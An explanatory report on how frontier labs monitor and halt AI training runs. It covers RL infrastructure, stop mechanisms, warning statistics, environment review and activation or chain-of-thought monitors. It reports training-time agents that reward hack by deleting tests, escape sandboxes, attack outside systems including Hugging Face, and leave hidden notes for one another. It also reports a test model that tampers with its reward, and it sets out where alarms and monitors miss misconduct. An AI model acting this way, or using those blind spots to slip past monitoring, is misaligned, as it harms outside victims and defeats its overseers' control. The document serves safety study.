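# Monitoring and halting AI training runs at frontier laboratories

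## What a training run is, and what it means to stop one

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to continue a piece of text. A training run is one continuous process of adjusting the weights on a cluster of chips, from a starting checkpoint to a final one. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights and the training state, from which engineers can resume training. At the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the strongest models, a run lasts weeks or months.

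Monitoring a training run means inspecting it while it proceeds, and halting it means stopping all or part of it before its planned end. Engineers have always done both to save money, since a run that goes wrong wastes time on expensive chips. Doing so for safety is newer, and it became a public issue in 2026. In August OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks. In November its competitor Anthropic postponed the start of its next model. The two companies stopped quite different things, and telling them apart requires knowing the parts of a training run.

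### The parts of a run

In pretraining, the first phase, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of one) in a large body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Nothing the model produces in this phase acts on another computer. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, and the training program adjusts the weights to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely.

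OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about their RL infrastructure, but other developers publish a good deal, and their designs share the same main parts. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Prime Intellect trained a model of 106 billion parameters with RL on up to 512 chips. A pool of workers, called the inference service, holds a copy of the weights and generates the model's text. The trainer, on a separate set of chips, computes new weights from finished attempts. A light program called the orchestrator hands out tasks, carries finished attempts to the trainer and carries new weights back to the workers. *CWM* (2025), Meta's report on a coding model, describes the same split between workers and trainers. Underneath, a cluster scheduler assigns machines to jobs and can take them away, and a checkpoint store keeps the saved weights.

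Each task is part of an environment, which also includes the task's tools, its data and the grader that assigns the reward. One attempt at a task is called an episode, or a "rollout". Some graders apply fixed rules, such as comparing an answer with a known one, while others are language models that act as judges. *Relax* (2026) describes a training system in which the judge runs as a separate service that can crash and recover without stopping the training loop.

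When the model issues a command, the command runs in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment set up for that episode. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one unit of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's sandbox platform, about 160 machines, serves some three million sandboxes a day and has held around 380,000 at once. One machine can host up to 3,200 containers, which share the core of the host's operating system, but only 800 small virtual machines, which isolate the model's code more strongly. DeepSeek treats that code as untrusted and separates the sandboxes from the training servers by network, with a single gateway for traffic between them.

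### One episode, from prompt to weight update

In an invented but typical task, the model must repair a bug in a software project so that its tests pass. The orchestrator draws the task and sends the prompt to a worker, while the platform prepares a sandbox containing the project. The model writes some reasoning, called its chain of thought, and then a command, perhaps to list the files. The sandbox runs the command and returns the output, which is added to the text the model continues. This cycle may repeat many times. Edited files, installed packages and programs left running all persist from one command to the next. When the model signals that it is finished, the grader runs the tests and assigns a reward, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

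One reward means little alone, so a common method has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results. Suppose that three of eight attempts pass. The average reward is 3/8, so each passing attempt scores 5/8 above the average and each failing one 3/8 below it. These differences are the "advantages". From a batch of episodes and their advantages the trainer computes a correction *g* and applies it:

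θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − gₙ

Here θₙ stands for the weights after *n* steps, and *g* already includes the step size. The update makes the text of passing attempts more probable and the text of failing attempts less probable. If all eight attempts had passed, or all had failed, every advantage would be zero. Senghaas and colleagues discard such groups because they provide no training signal.

The calculation does not account for how an attempt succeeded. If one of the three passing attempts deleted the failing test, the update makes that deletion more likely, along with everything else the model did in that episode. Earning the reward without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking, and RL reinforces it as readily as doing the task properly unless the grader detects the difference.

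In a modern run these stages overlap. While the trainer computes θ₁, the workers are already producing the next episodes with θ₀. Prime Intellect's system interrupts text generation when new weights arrive, loads them and continues the same episode, so a single episode may contain text from several successive versions of the model. *Part II* (2025) describes how ROLL Flash pauses episode collection at each training step, distributes the new weights and resumes. The system in *MintAct* (2026), which trains agents to operate digital environments, stops issuing new tasks and lets requests already under way finish first.

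The software that runs RL routinely pauses individual parts, but this leaves the other parts running. If only the trainer stops, learning ends, but the workers can keep generating commands and the sandboxes can keep executing them. The trainer can also keep learning from queued episodes after the workers stop. Huang and colleagues built DeepSeek's sandboxes to keep their state when the scheduler takes chips away from a training job, a sensible design for long tasks. A stop that reaches only the chips may therefore leave sandboxes behind until an operator closes them or their time limit expires.

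### A model that acts before anyone has judged it

Laboratories developed their safety practices around the release of a model. They trained the model, tested it, and then decided who could use it and with what protections. That order made sense as long as a model in training produced only text that nobody outside the laboratory read. It no longer makes sense for reinforcement learning with tools, because untested versions of the model send commands to networks and services thousands of times an hour and are rewarded for getting results.

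*Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's report on its ROME model, contains an early account of a model misbehaving during RL training. Engineers investigated what looked like an ordinary security incident and traced it to the model, which had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted computing power to its own purposes without being prompted to do either. The report shows that this can happen but gives little idea of how often.

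OpenAI's experience in 2026 is harder to dismiss as an oddity. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes RL runs, begun in May and June, in which agents (models working through tools) reached the internet from environments where OpenAI had not enabled internet access. One of the resulting models later drove the July intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI never meant to release these research models, so no release check, however strict, would have applied to them.

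Such a run can cause two kinds of harm, and a halt affects them differently. The first is harmful events during training, such as a file being altered or a password being copied to someone else's server. A halt prevents further events but doesn't undo those that have already happened. The second is a harmful tendency that the updates have built into the model's weights. A halt stops this tendency from growing, but it remains in the checkpoint and becomes active again whenever somebody runs that file. It may also persist in any later model that engineers train from the checkpoint.

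OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a clear case of the second kind. An agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it into its answer and received a positive reward, which reinforced the behaviour. When OpenAI later reviewed the models' reasoning, it found that this kind of cheating had increased over the runs that contributed to the incident.

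Cleaning up the machines does not reverse the changes training has already made to a model's weights. Agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal server for software packages. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the server in early July, but by 8 July agents running on a model from that period of training had found a new way to leave notes on it. OpenAI thinks the model's exposure to the messages during training likely made the idea more available to them. This is plausible, but nobody has trained the same model without that exposure to compare.

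### From one blocked action to a whole cluster

"Stopping the run" can mean at least seven things, and most public statements about pauses leave some doubt about which is meant. The smallest kind of stop is blocking a single action. On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the episode continued and the same agent then found a way around the controls. Blocking an action is fast and takes few resources, but the model can try again.

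Ending the episode removes that freedom, at least for one attempt. Training systems also discard episodes for reasons unrelated to safety. Prime Intellect's system, for example, discards any episode generated with too many versions of the weights. If a laboratory ends an episode for misconduct, it must also decide whether to send the partial episode to the trainer.

If the fault is in the task, the laboratory can withdraw the environment and continue the rest of the run. OpenAI did the equivalent on 20 July, when it blocked ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, from running and removed it from its index. OpenAI was using ExploitGym as an evaluation, which measures a model without updating its weights, but a laboratory can withdraw an environment from an RL run the same way.

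A pause stops a run with the intention of resuming it and does not change the weights. OpenAI's two-week pause in August covered RL on its latest models intended for deployment, but not all training. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and widen its monitoring.

Only a rollback changes what the model has learned. It discards recent training and resumes from an earlier checkpoint. If reward hacking took hold around step 4,000, a copy from step 3,500 may be free of it, though the tendency could have begun before anyone could measure it. Rolling back is an ordinary operation. Prime Intellect's inference servers, for example, have a command that resets them to the base model between experiments, which amounts to a rollback to the start.

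Cancellation ends a run for good. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running the model) for the research model behind the intrusion and for the models derived from it. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. OpenAI had reported the model family's workloads shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint that saw little use.

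The largest stops take down services that many runs share. OpenAI took its compromised package server offline on 5 July and began a full rebuild of a research cluster later that month. After the intrusion, it also paused its frontier models in the research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. Stops of this size halt problems that no one has yet located, but they also interrupt much unrelated work. OpenAI had to examine each workload before letting it resume.

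Anthropic's decision in November falls outside this scale because the run had not started, although the post reporting it uses the word "paused" in its title. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. A laboratory can postpone a run by leaving it off the schedule, but it needs mechanisms that work under pressure to halt one that is already acting on live systems.

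### Why the machinery is load-bearing

Laboratories have made public commitments that depend on monitoring and halting training runs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, finds that such policies set conditions for halting development where a developer's protections fall short. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, whatever the plans for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause at that level. The framework's wording is a little weaker, because it requires sufficient safeguards and a pause follows only where they are missing. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Anthropic had agreed to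 pause development if certain capabilities were discovered, but softened that language in February.

A promise to pause or contain a training run can be kept only if the steps that carry it out work. First, a monitor, meaning any system that inspects a run and raises an alert, has to detect the behaviour. Monitors can read training statistics, the model's actions or its chain of thought. Another kind, the activation classifier, is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity as it produces each token. The alert has to reach a person or program with the authority to act, and the decision has to come in time. Then the stop path has to work. It consists of the people, permissions, software and network controls between the decision to halt and the moment the model no longer acts or learns. Finally, the halt has to cover every running copy.

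Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five steps succeeds nine times in ten and that they fail independently. The whole sequence then succeeds about 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Independence is an optimistic assumption, because if the monitor and the stop controls run on the same cluster, one intruder with administrator rights there can disable both. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained such rights on a research cluster. When one fault disables several safeguards at once, reliability engineers call it a common-cause failure.

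Engineers also design training systems to keep running through faults, which can conflict with the need to stop them. Graders recover by themselves, sandboxes survive interruptions, and schedulers restart lost jobs. A safeguard may instead need to be fail-closed, meaning that it stops the run when the monitor or its connection fails. Every monitoring fault then causes lost training time. A laboratory that accepts this loss must still give others reason to believe that the stop will work. The usual way to do so is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough in a stated setting.

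## Warning signs in training statistics and training environments

The easiest way to monitor a training run is to read the statistics that the training software already computes. Engineers plot these at every step, and a good plot shows early when a run is about to waste chip time. Plots are much worse at showing that a model has learned to cheat, so laboratories also inspect the environments from which the model learns.

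### The numbers a run produces

The main number in pretraining is the loss, which is the average, over a batch of text, of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.09 corresponds to a typical probability of about 12 per cent. From the loss the trainer computes the gradient, a list with one slope per weight, each showing how a small change in that weight would change the loss. The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of these slopes. A large norm means that the loss on that batch changes steeply when the weights move in some direction.

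In RL, engineers also watch the average reward, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task, and the length of episodes in tokens or commands. Two further numbers describe the model's choices. RL researchers call the model a policy, written π, because it gives a probability to every possible next token *y* after the text so far, *x*. Its entropy measures how open that choice is:

H = −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x)

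Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.33. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from a reference model, usually the copy from which RL began:

D(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and engineers usually average the result over many positions in the text. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the trained model splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The divergence is zero only when both models assign the same probability to every token.

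Most changes in these numbers have an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one.

| Number | What a sudden change can mean | What a slow change can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Bad data, a hardware fault or an unstable optimiser | Ordinary learning if it falls, trouble if it stalls or climbs |
| Gradient norm | An update large enough to damage the weights | Growing instability, or, near zero, nothing left to learn from |
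| Reward | A grader fault, a broken tool or a newly found shortcut | Real progress or spreading reward hacking |
| Entropy | A bad update | The model settling on a few answers, right or wrong |
| Episode length | A tool that fails at once, or an early exit that earns reward | More thorough work, padding, or episodes that run to the limit |
| KL divergence | A lurch away from earlier behaviour | Steady drift, possibly away from earlier safety training |

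A laboratory that wants to act on such numbers has to choose its thresholds before the run. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL for language models, suggests, as starting points, intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, treating a KL divergence above roughly 0.5 as too high, and capping the gradient norm at 1.0. It says the warning usually comes 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve breaks, and rates entropy the most predictive signal. A plausible mechanism comes from *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which found that models with lower entropy produce less varied answers, and once all attempts at a task come out alike, their rewards match and the advantages fall to zero.

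A fixed entropy threshold also raises false alarms. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes runs whose entropy dipped to 0.095 and 0.094 without a collapse, and another that reached 0.04 just before its performance jumped from 28 to 59 per cent. A threshold of 0.10 could have stopped that last run shortly before its best result. The paper's rule instead requires falling entropy together with near-perfect scores on a prediction reward and episodes close to maximum length. It flagged three collapses that were not used to set the rule, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance. Combining the signals reduced false alarms but limited the rule to one kind of failure. It missed two collapses in another set-up because the episodes there never grew to the limit.

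### An alarm for spikes

A common alarm compares each new value with the recent past. It takes the average μ and standard deviation σ of the last few values and computes how many standard deviations the new value *x* lies from the average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Suppose the last eight losses were 2.10, 2.08, 2.11, 2.09, 2.10, 2.07, 2.09 and 2.08. Their average is 2.09 and their standard deviation about 0.012. With the threshold at z = 5, the alarm goes off for any loss above roughly 2.15. If the next loss is 2.45, z is about 29, which is clearly abnormal.

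Developers use rules of this type on real runs. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, flags a loss spike when a robust version of the same score exceeds 5. Its developers restarted the run at some points, which removed the spikes at those points from the final training history. *ZClip* (2025) applies the score to the gradient norm, using a running average that gives recent steps more weight, and automatically shrinks any gradient above the threshold so that training can continue.

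Automatic repair makes sense because loss spikes often come from the training procedure itself. In small language models, *SPAM* (2025) found that bumps in the loss coincided with sudden, extremely large gradients. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traced seven spikes in one run to Adam, the standard rule for turning gradients into weight changes, and made spikes rarer by changing one of Adam's settings. A loss spike is therefore a good reason to look at the run, but weak evidence that the model has learned anything dangerous.

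The same alarm can miss a steady rise in reward. Suppose the average reward has hovered around 0.41, again with a standard deviation of 0.012, when a few attempts at the bug-repair task succeed by deleting the failing test. The updates make that trick more common, and reward climbs by 0.01 a step for fifty steps, reaching 0.91. The alarm never goes off, because the recent average rises too and the recent values spread out. Once the window contains only rising values, each new one is 0.045 above the average, but the standard deviation has grown to 0.023, so z settles at about 2. A steeper climb wouldn't trigger the alarm either, because a steady rise of any slope gives the same ratio in an eight-step window.

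Engineers could lower the threshold or add an alarm for trends, but RL is meant to raise reward, and a model that was learning to repair bugs properly could produce the same curve. No rule applied to that curve alone can separate the two cases, because the grader gave both the same reward.

KL divergence does not reliably reveal important changes in a model's behavior, because averaging it over an episode can make them look small. For example, deleting a test may take only ten tokens in an episode of 5,000. Even if each of those tokens adds 3 to the sum, which is a very large shift, the average over the episode rises by only 0.006.

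Training statistics can look healthy while a run is failing. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model in successive rounds, and over the first four its internal reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 while its scores on agent tasks collapsed. In the fourth round, the KL divergence and the gradient norm were both lower than in any earlier round. The failure became visible in the fifth round, when all four attempts at each task came out nearly identical and the gradient norm fell to about 0.003. The KL divergence peaked at 0.74 and then fell to 0.055, the lowest final value of any round, because a penalty in the training formula pulled the model, which was learning nothing, back towards the reference. An engineer who looked only at final KL values would have judged this round the most stable.

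### Checking the tasks

Someone has to check the environments that produce rewards, because a reward can be wrong and a run can repeat the mistake thousands of times. A grader may accept work that does not do the task, in which case it rewards cheating as well as honest work. An environment may also set a task that has no honest solution, which leaves cheating as the only way to earn the reward.

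Much of the checking can happen before the run. A language model can read the prompt, the tools and the grader's code and look for mismatches, such as an instruction that the grader never enforces. Engineers can also test the grader with solutions they already understand. If it fails a correct solution, the environment is broken. It should also reject an empty solution or one that deletes the tests.

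Many tasks have no known solution, which makes it harder to test whether they are sound. A strong model with a true success rate of 10 per cent on a task will fail twenty times in a row about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰), so twenty failures do not show that the task is impossible. Even if the model passes all twenty times, the task may be unsound, because the model may have used the same shortcut each time.

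According to Anthropic's April 2026 risk update, the company screened training environments for reward hacks and for conflicts between the prompt and the reward before training Claude Mythos Preview. It separately screened for environments in which gaining power or resources would help the model earn reward, and none scored highly. The main screen found many faults, which engineers fixed. Anthropic had not measured how many faults it missed, and it knew of some that it had caught too late to keep out of training.

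During the run, automated monitors read episodes for problems that the screening missed. Anthropic tested a main component of this system on realistic reward hacks, and it detected about 90 per cent of them often enough that they would have counted as a severe issue if they had appeared in training. The component did not reliably catch a model that completed only the part of a task that the grader checks, or one that stated a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it. A person skimming the transcript might well miss these too, because each looks like ordinary work with a small omission or mistake.

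Tasks without an honest solution deserve special attention because they reward a model for persisting by dishonest means. Anthropic's alignment assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, published in September 2026, describes faulty environments in which the model had to operate mock websites and the intended solution was unavailable. The model fabricated data, guessed large numbers of passwords and reset other accounts' passwords, sometimes reasoning that this was acceptable in a simulation. Such reasoning alongside reckless or dishonest behaviour appeared in about 0.025 per cent of the RL episodes of Claude Mythos 5, a later model. At that rate, a run of a million episodes would contain about 250 such cases, too few to noticeably change the averages on a dashboard.

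A solvability test before the run can't catch a task that becomes impossible partway through. In a January 2026 evaluation, an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times, and eventually broke into a machine belonging to an outside company. An environment therefore also needs a working way for the model to stop, and a grader that does not penalise it for stopping.

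### Anthropic's freeze of April 2026

Reviewing training environments takes a lot of work, and the number of environments keeps growing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives the fullest public account of a review system that could not keep up.

Anthropic began building tools to monitor what models learn in RL after noticing only late in Claude Sonnet 3.7's training that the model tended to reward hack. The tools grew from a handful of classifiers into an automated review of every environment before and during runs. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than the system could vet them. Each flagged environment needed a human decision, and new faults appeared faster than staff could fix or remove them. In February, the company had discarded three days of one run because of reward hacking, and it had found that some runs had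 accidentally trained on chains of thought.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for roughly a month so that engineers could rebuild the underlying system. This was a narrower measure than a halt to training. The engineers introduced a common specification for rewards and environments and rebuilt the review process, while the staff responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Every repaired environment then had to be re-certified before it could be used in another run, since a repair can introduce faults that the earlier approval did not cover.

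During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. A flagged environment may supply many episodes or very few, so the figure does not mean that 10 per cent of training rewarded cheating. It also excludes flaws that nobody flagged. Anthropic had been building detection tools for several model generations, so a laboratory with less review is unlikely to have had a cleaner mix.

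Human review may have been the weakest step. Anthropic found cases in which reviewers had dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 environments, 100 are flawed, and an automated review flags 90 of these along with 10 per cent of the sound ones. The reviewers receive 180 flags, half of them wrong. If they get used to false alarms and dismiss one in five of the correct flags, human error leaves 18 flawed environments in training, in addition to the 10 that the software missed.

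Anthropic says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make the flags more precise. Stricter criteria will leave more sound environments waiting for review, and their owners have training schedules to keep. A laboratory under pressure will be tempted to relax the criteria again, so it should record every dismissal and periodically have someone else recheck a sample.

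### Training on eighty hackable environments

Earlier work suggested that a flawed training environment for coding can cause harm beyond unreliable code. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe a 2025 study by Anthropic in which models that discovered reward hacks in coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations.

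In a larger test at Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*) trained a model the size of Claude Opus with large-scale RL on 80 of the company's real environments. Each environment had either been reward-hacked in at least one earlier run or failed a quality review because a model could hack it. The team called the resulting model Hacker-Opus, and they consider the experiment a plausible stand-in for an actual run without Anthropic's efforts to prevent and detect reward hacking.

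They then placed the model in simulated cyber evaluations, in which a second language model generated the computer systems' response to every command. In one simulation, based on an incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute, Hacker-Opus learned that it had access to the real internet and that targets outside the exercise were off limits. It attacked an outside company's systems even after describing them as real. In another, based on the Hugging Face intrusion, it attacked the package server, stole credentials, moved through the cluster and tried to take over the grader. In a third, it found notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face but stopped on ethical grounds. Hacker-Opus confirmed that the site appeared real, then attacked it to get the answer key.

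Besides hacking, Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons when that would satisfy a grader. When no grader was apparent and misconduct would not earn a high reward, it appeared aligned, and the team found no sign of self-preservation or of plans to gain reward beyond the current episode. Qi and colleagues report that ordinary tests of the model's behaviour give very little indication that anything is wrong. The difficulty of discovering the damage after training is a strong reason to catch the fault in the environment beforehand.

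The checkpoint from which the experiment started is the most informative comparison, and it never carried out an unauthorised attack in these simulations. Anthropic later made a broader comparison using a simplified version of the Hugging Face scenario, with deliberately easy exploits so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 from the same line of research attacked in 38 per cent of runs (error range roughly 26 to 52 per cent), while eight production models attacked in none.

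These results are good evidence that the extra training made the model more dangerous, but weaker evidence about which feature of that training was responsible. The starting checkpoint had received neither the reward hacking nor the additional RL, so comparing it with Hacker-Opus cannot fully separate the two causes. A run of the same length on repaired versions of the 80 environments would separate them. The production models help a little, since they had also gone through a great deal of RL, but they differ from Hacker-Opus in many other ways. The share of bad tasks matters too. All 80 environments were chosen because a model can hack them, whereas reviewers flagged a little over a tenth of the production mix, and nobody has published how the harm grows with that share.

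The experiment also does not establish what caused the real incidents of 2026. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor. Anthropic investigated Claude Mythos 5 after it uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning behind the upload. Mythos 5's behaviour in one simulation was a poor guide to its behaviour in another. It attacked in none of the runs of the simplified Hugging Face test, but took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs of a simulation where the only solution lay outside the permitted scope.

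The investigation found it likely contributed that Anthropic had left out environments that deliberately set an impossible task and reward the model only for accepting failure. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these environments and one without, and chose the second, partly because employees found it more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake. In a later comparison, a copy trained on a broader set of such environments averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the final model. Removing bad tasks and adding tasks that reward restraint therefore seem to be separate jobs.

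*Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*, an outside commentary, accepts that repairing environments is worthwhile but denies that it solves the underlying problem. One contributor to the discussion of it argues that a laboratory doesn't need to remove every hackable task if it catches and punishes cheating often enough to make cheating not worth trying. The results of monitoring for cheating would then become part of the reward, which carries its own risks.

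The harder objection is that a training record with no cheating fits both a model that does not cheat and one that cheats only when cheating is to its advantage. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler case of the same ambiguity. A game-playing agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. While the coin stayed there, the agent scored the same as one that had learned to seek the coin.

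## Monitors that read the model's actions, reasoning and activations

Laboratories also inspect individual episodes, because an average over thousands of episodes can hide the one in which an agent broke into another company's machine, and people reviewing the environments cannot foresee everything a model will try in them. An RL run produces far more text than people can read, so other models read most of it, and people see only what those models pass on.

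### Three records of one episode

The record of an episode contains the model's actions (its commands and the output they returned) and its chain of thought. While the model runs, engineers can also inspect its activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it produces each token.

Actions are the most solid evidence, because they do the damage, but they can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and it took the instruction to cover the alerts as well. Judged by its commands alone, this looks like sabotage. A laboratory would respond differently to a misread instruction than to an attempt to escape supervision, even though the alerts are off in both cases.

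Monitoring a model's chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. But a model may leave its intentions out of its written reasoning, while its activations can be monitored whatever it writes. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and the company used this signal to build detectors that work while the model runs. Despite the title, the signal does not necessarily mean that the model knows it is cheating, but a detector only needs the signal to correlate with cheating.

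### OpenAI's multistage monitor

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on frontier RL runs and internal use of its frontier models, and did not monitor all other runs in which models could use tools. The intrusion into Hugging Face began in one of these gaps, during internal cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in those evaluations.

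The system that OpenAI announced in August works in stages that use increasing amounts of computing power. Suppose the agent in the bug-repair task finds a password and uses it to open a server that holds the hidden tests. Activation classifiers score the model's internal activity at every token, and the scores rise as the agent writes the command. The system then passes the episode to an automated investigator, which checks the tool actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the concern persists, investigators with more computing power take over, and the system finally alerts people, which OpenAI aims to do within 30 minutes.

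OpenAI requires this monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its 2026 models. In early August, it concluded that the more capable GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking ability, and extended the requirement to all inference of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says these monitors evaluate the chain of thought and trigger a security response that can interrupt risky activity. The requirement does not cover RL without tools, where a model can still learn to cheat but cannot act on other systems.

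OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much compute as the inference being monitored, with large differences between workloads. If 1,000 chips generate the episodes, monitoring them takes about 200 more. The estimate leaves out the chips that compute weight updates, so monitoring adds a smaller percentage to the compute for the whole run. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it now monitors.

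Because the classifiers use almost no compute, the estimate also hints at what share of episodes reaches the later stages. If only one episode in a hundred reached the investigators, they would have to use twenty times as much compute on it as the model used to produce it, to match the estimate. It seems more likely that a much larger share reaches them.

By autumn OpenAI had reorganised the system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes four layers, numbered 0 to 3. Layer 0 is the activation classifiers, which OpenAI tunes to flag as many potential problems as possible, even though this causes more false alarms. At layer 1 a language model reviews the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the context the agent had when it acted. At layer 2 an investigating agent can read the agent's whole history and run code in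 an isolated environment to check the evidence. For workloads that OpenAI describes as sensitive, layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that episodes from frontier RL runs now skip the classifiers and go directly to the model reviewer, as does all internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer reads them at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window (the text it can take in at once). OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

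The best evidence for the system so far is its response to a real escape. In September a model in training reached the internet through a faulty network setting, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI also ran the new monitors on recorded activity from the July intrusion. They raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence because OpenAI had already studied the incident in detail and nobody has published an independent check.

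### Inside an activation classifier

An activation classifier, also called a probe, is usually a very simple formula attached to a very large model. At each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers, *h*, perhaps ten thousand long. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

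s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

To train it, engineers collect examples and label them, with *y* = 1 for the behaviour they want to detect and *y* = 0 for everything else. They run the examples through the model, save the activations from one layer, and choose *w* and *b* to make the average of this penalty as small as possible:

L = −[y log s + (1 − y) log(1 − s)]

Logistic regression can train a classifier on the model's activations, with a large penalty when the classifier is confident and wrong. This training does not change the model's own weights. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) treats this method as one of the two common ways to monitor a language model. The other is to ask a second language model.

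For example, a classifier that reads only three activations might have weights w = (1.5, −0.5, 2) and bias b = −3. A token with activations (2, −1, 0.5) gives a total of 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 and a score of 0.82, while a token with (0.5, 1, 0.2) gives −2.35 and a score of 0.09. With ten thousand activations, the classifier needs about 20,000 operations per token. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token needs about 200 billion operations, ten million times as many, so engineers can run the classifier on every token with little added computation.

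Classifiers that use little compute can still be useful. In work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, Anthropic found that probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 per cent of the size of the monitored model. The probes also worked well as the first stage of a two-stage system. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use such systems in deployment, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by a team at Anthropic, presents classifiers against jailbreaks as practical and efficient safeguards. However, good results at detecting users' dangerous requests do not guarantee good results at detecting a model's own misconduct.

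The classifier's token scores still have to be combined into a verdict on the whole episode. One rule is to flag an episode if any token in it is flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless token in a thousand, and errors on different tokens are independent, this rule would raise a false alarm on more than 99 per cent of harmless 5,000-token episodes (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰). Averaging the scores over the episode can instead miss bad behaviour because, as with KL divergence, a few telling tokens hardly move the average. One compromise is to average over short stretches and use the highest result.

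The more serious difficulty is finding examples to learn from, because real misconduct is rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this problem on spam and honesty tasks. When there were very few positive examples, each one improved the classifiers more, on average, if the researchers added many negative examples than if they kept the two classes equal. This helps with kinds of misconduct that a laboratory has already seen at least once.

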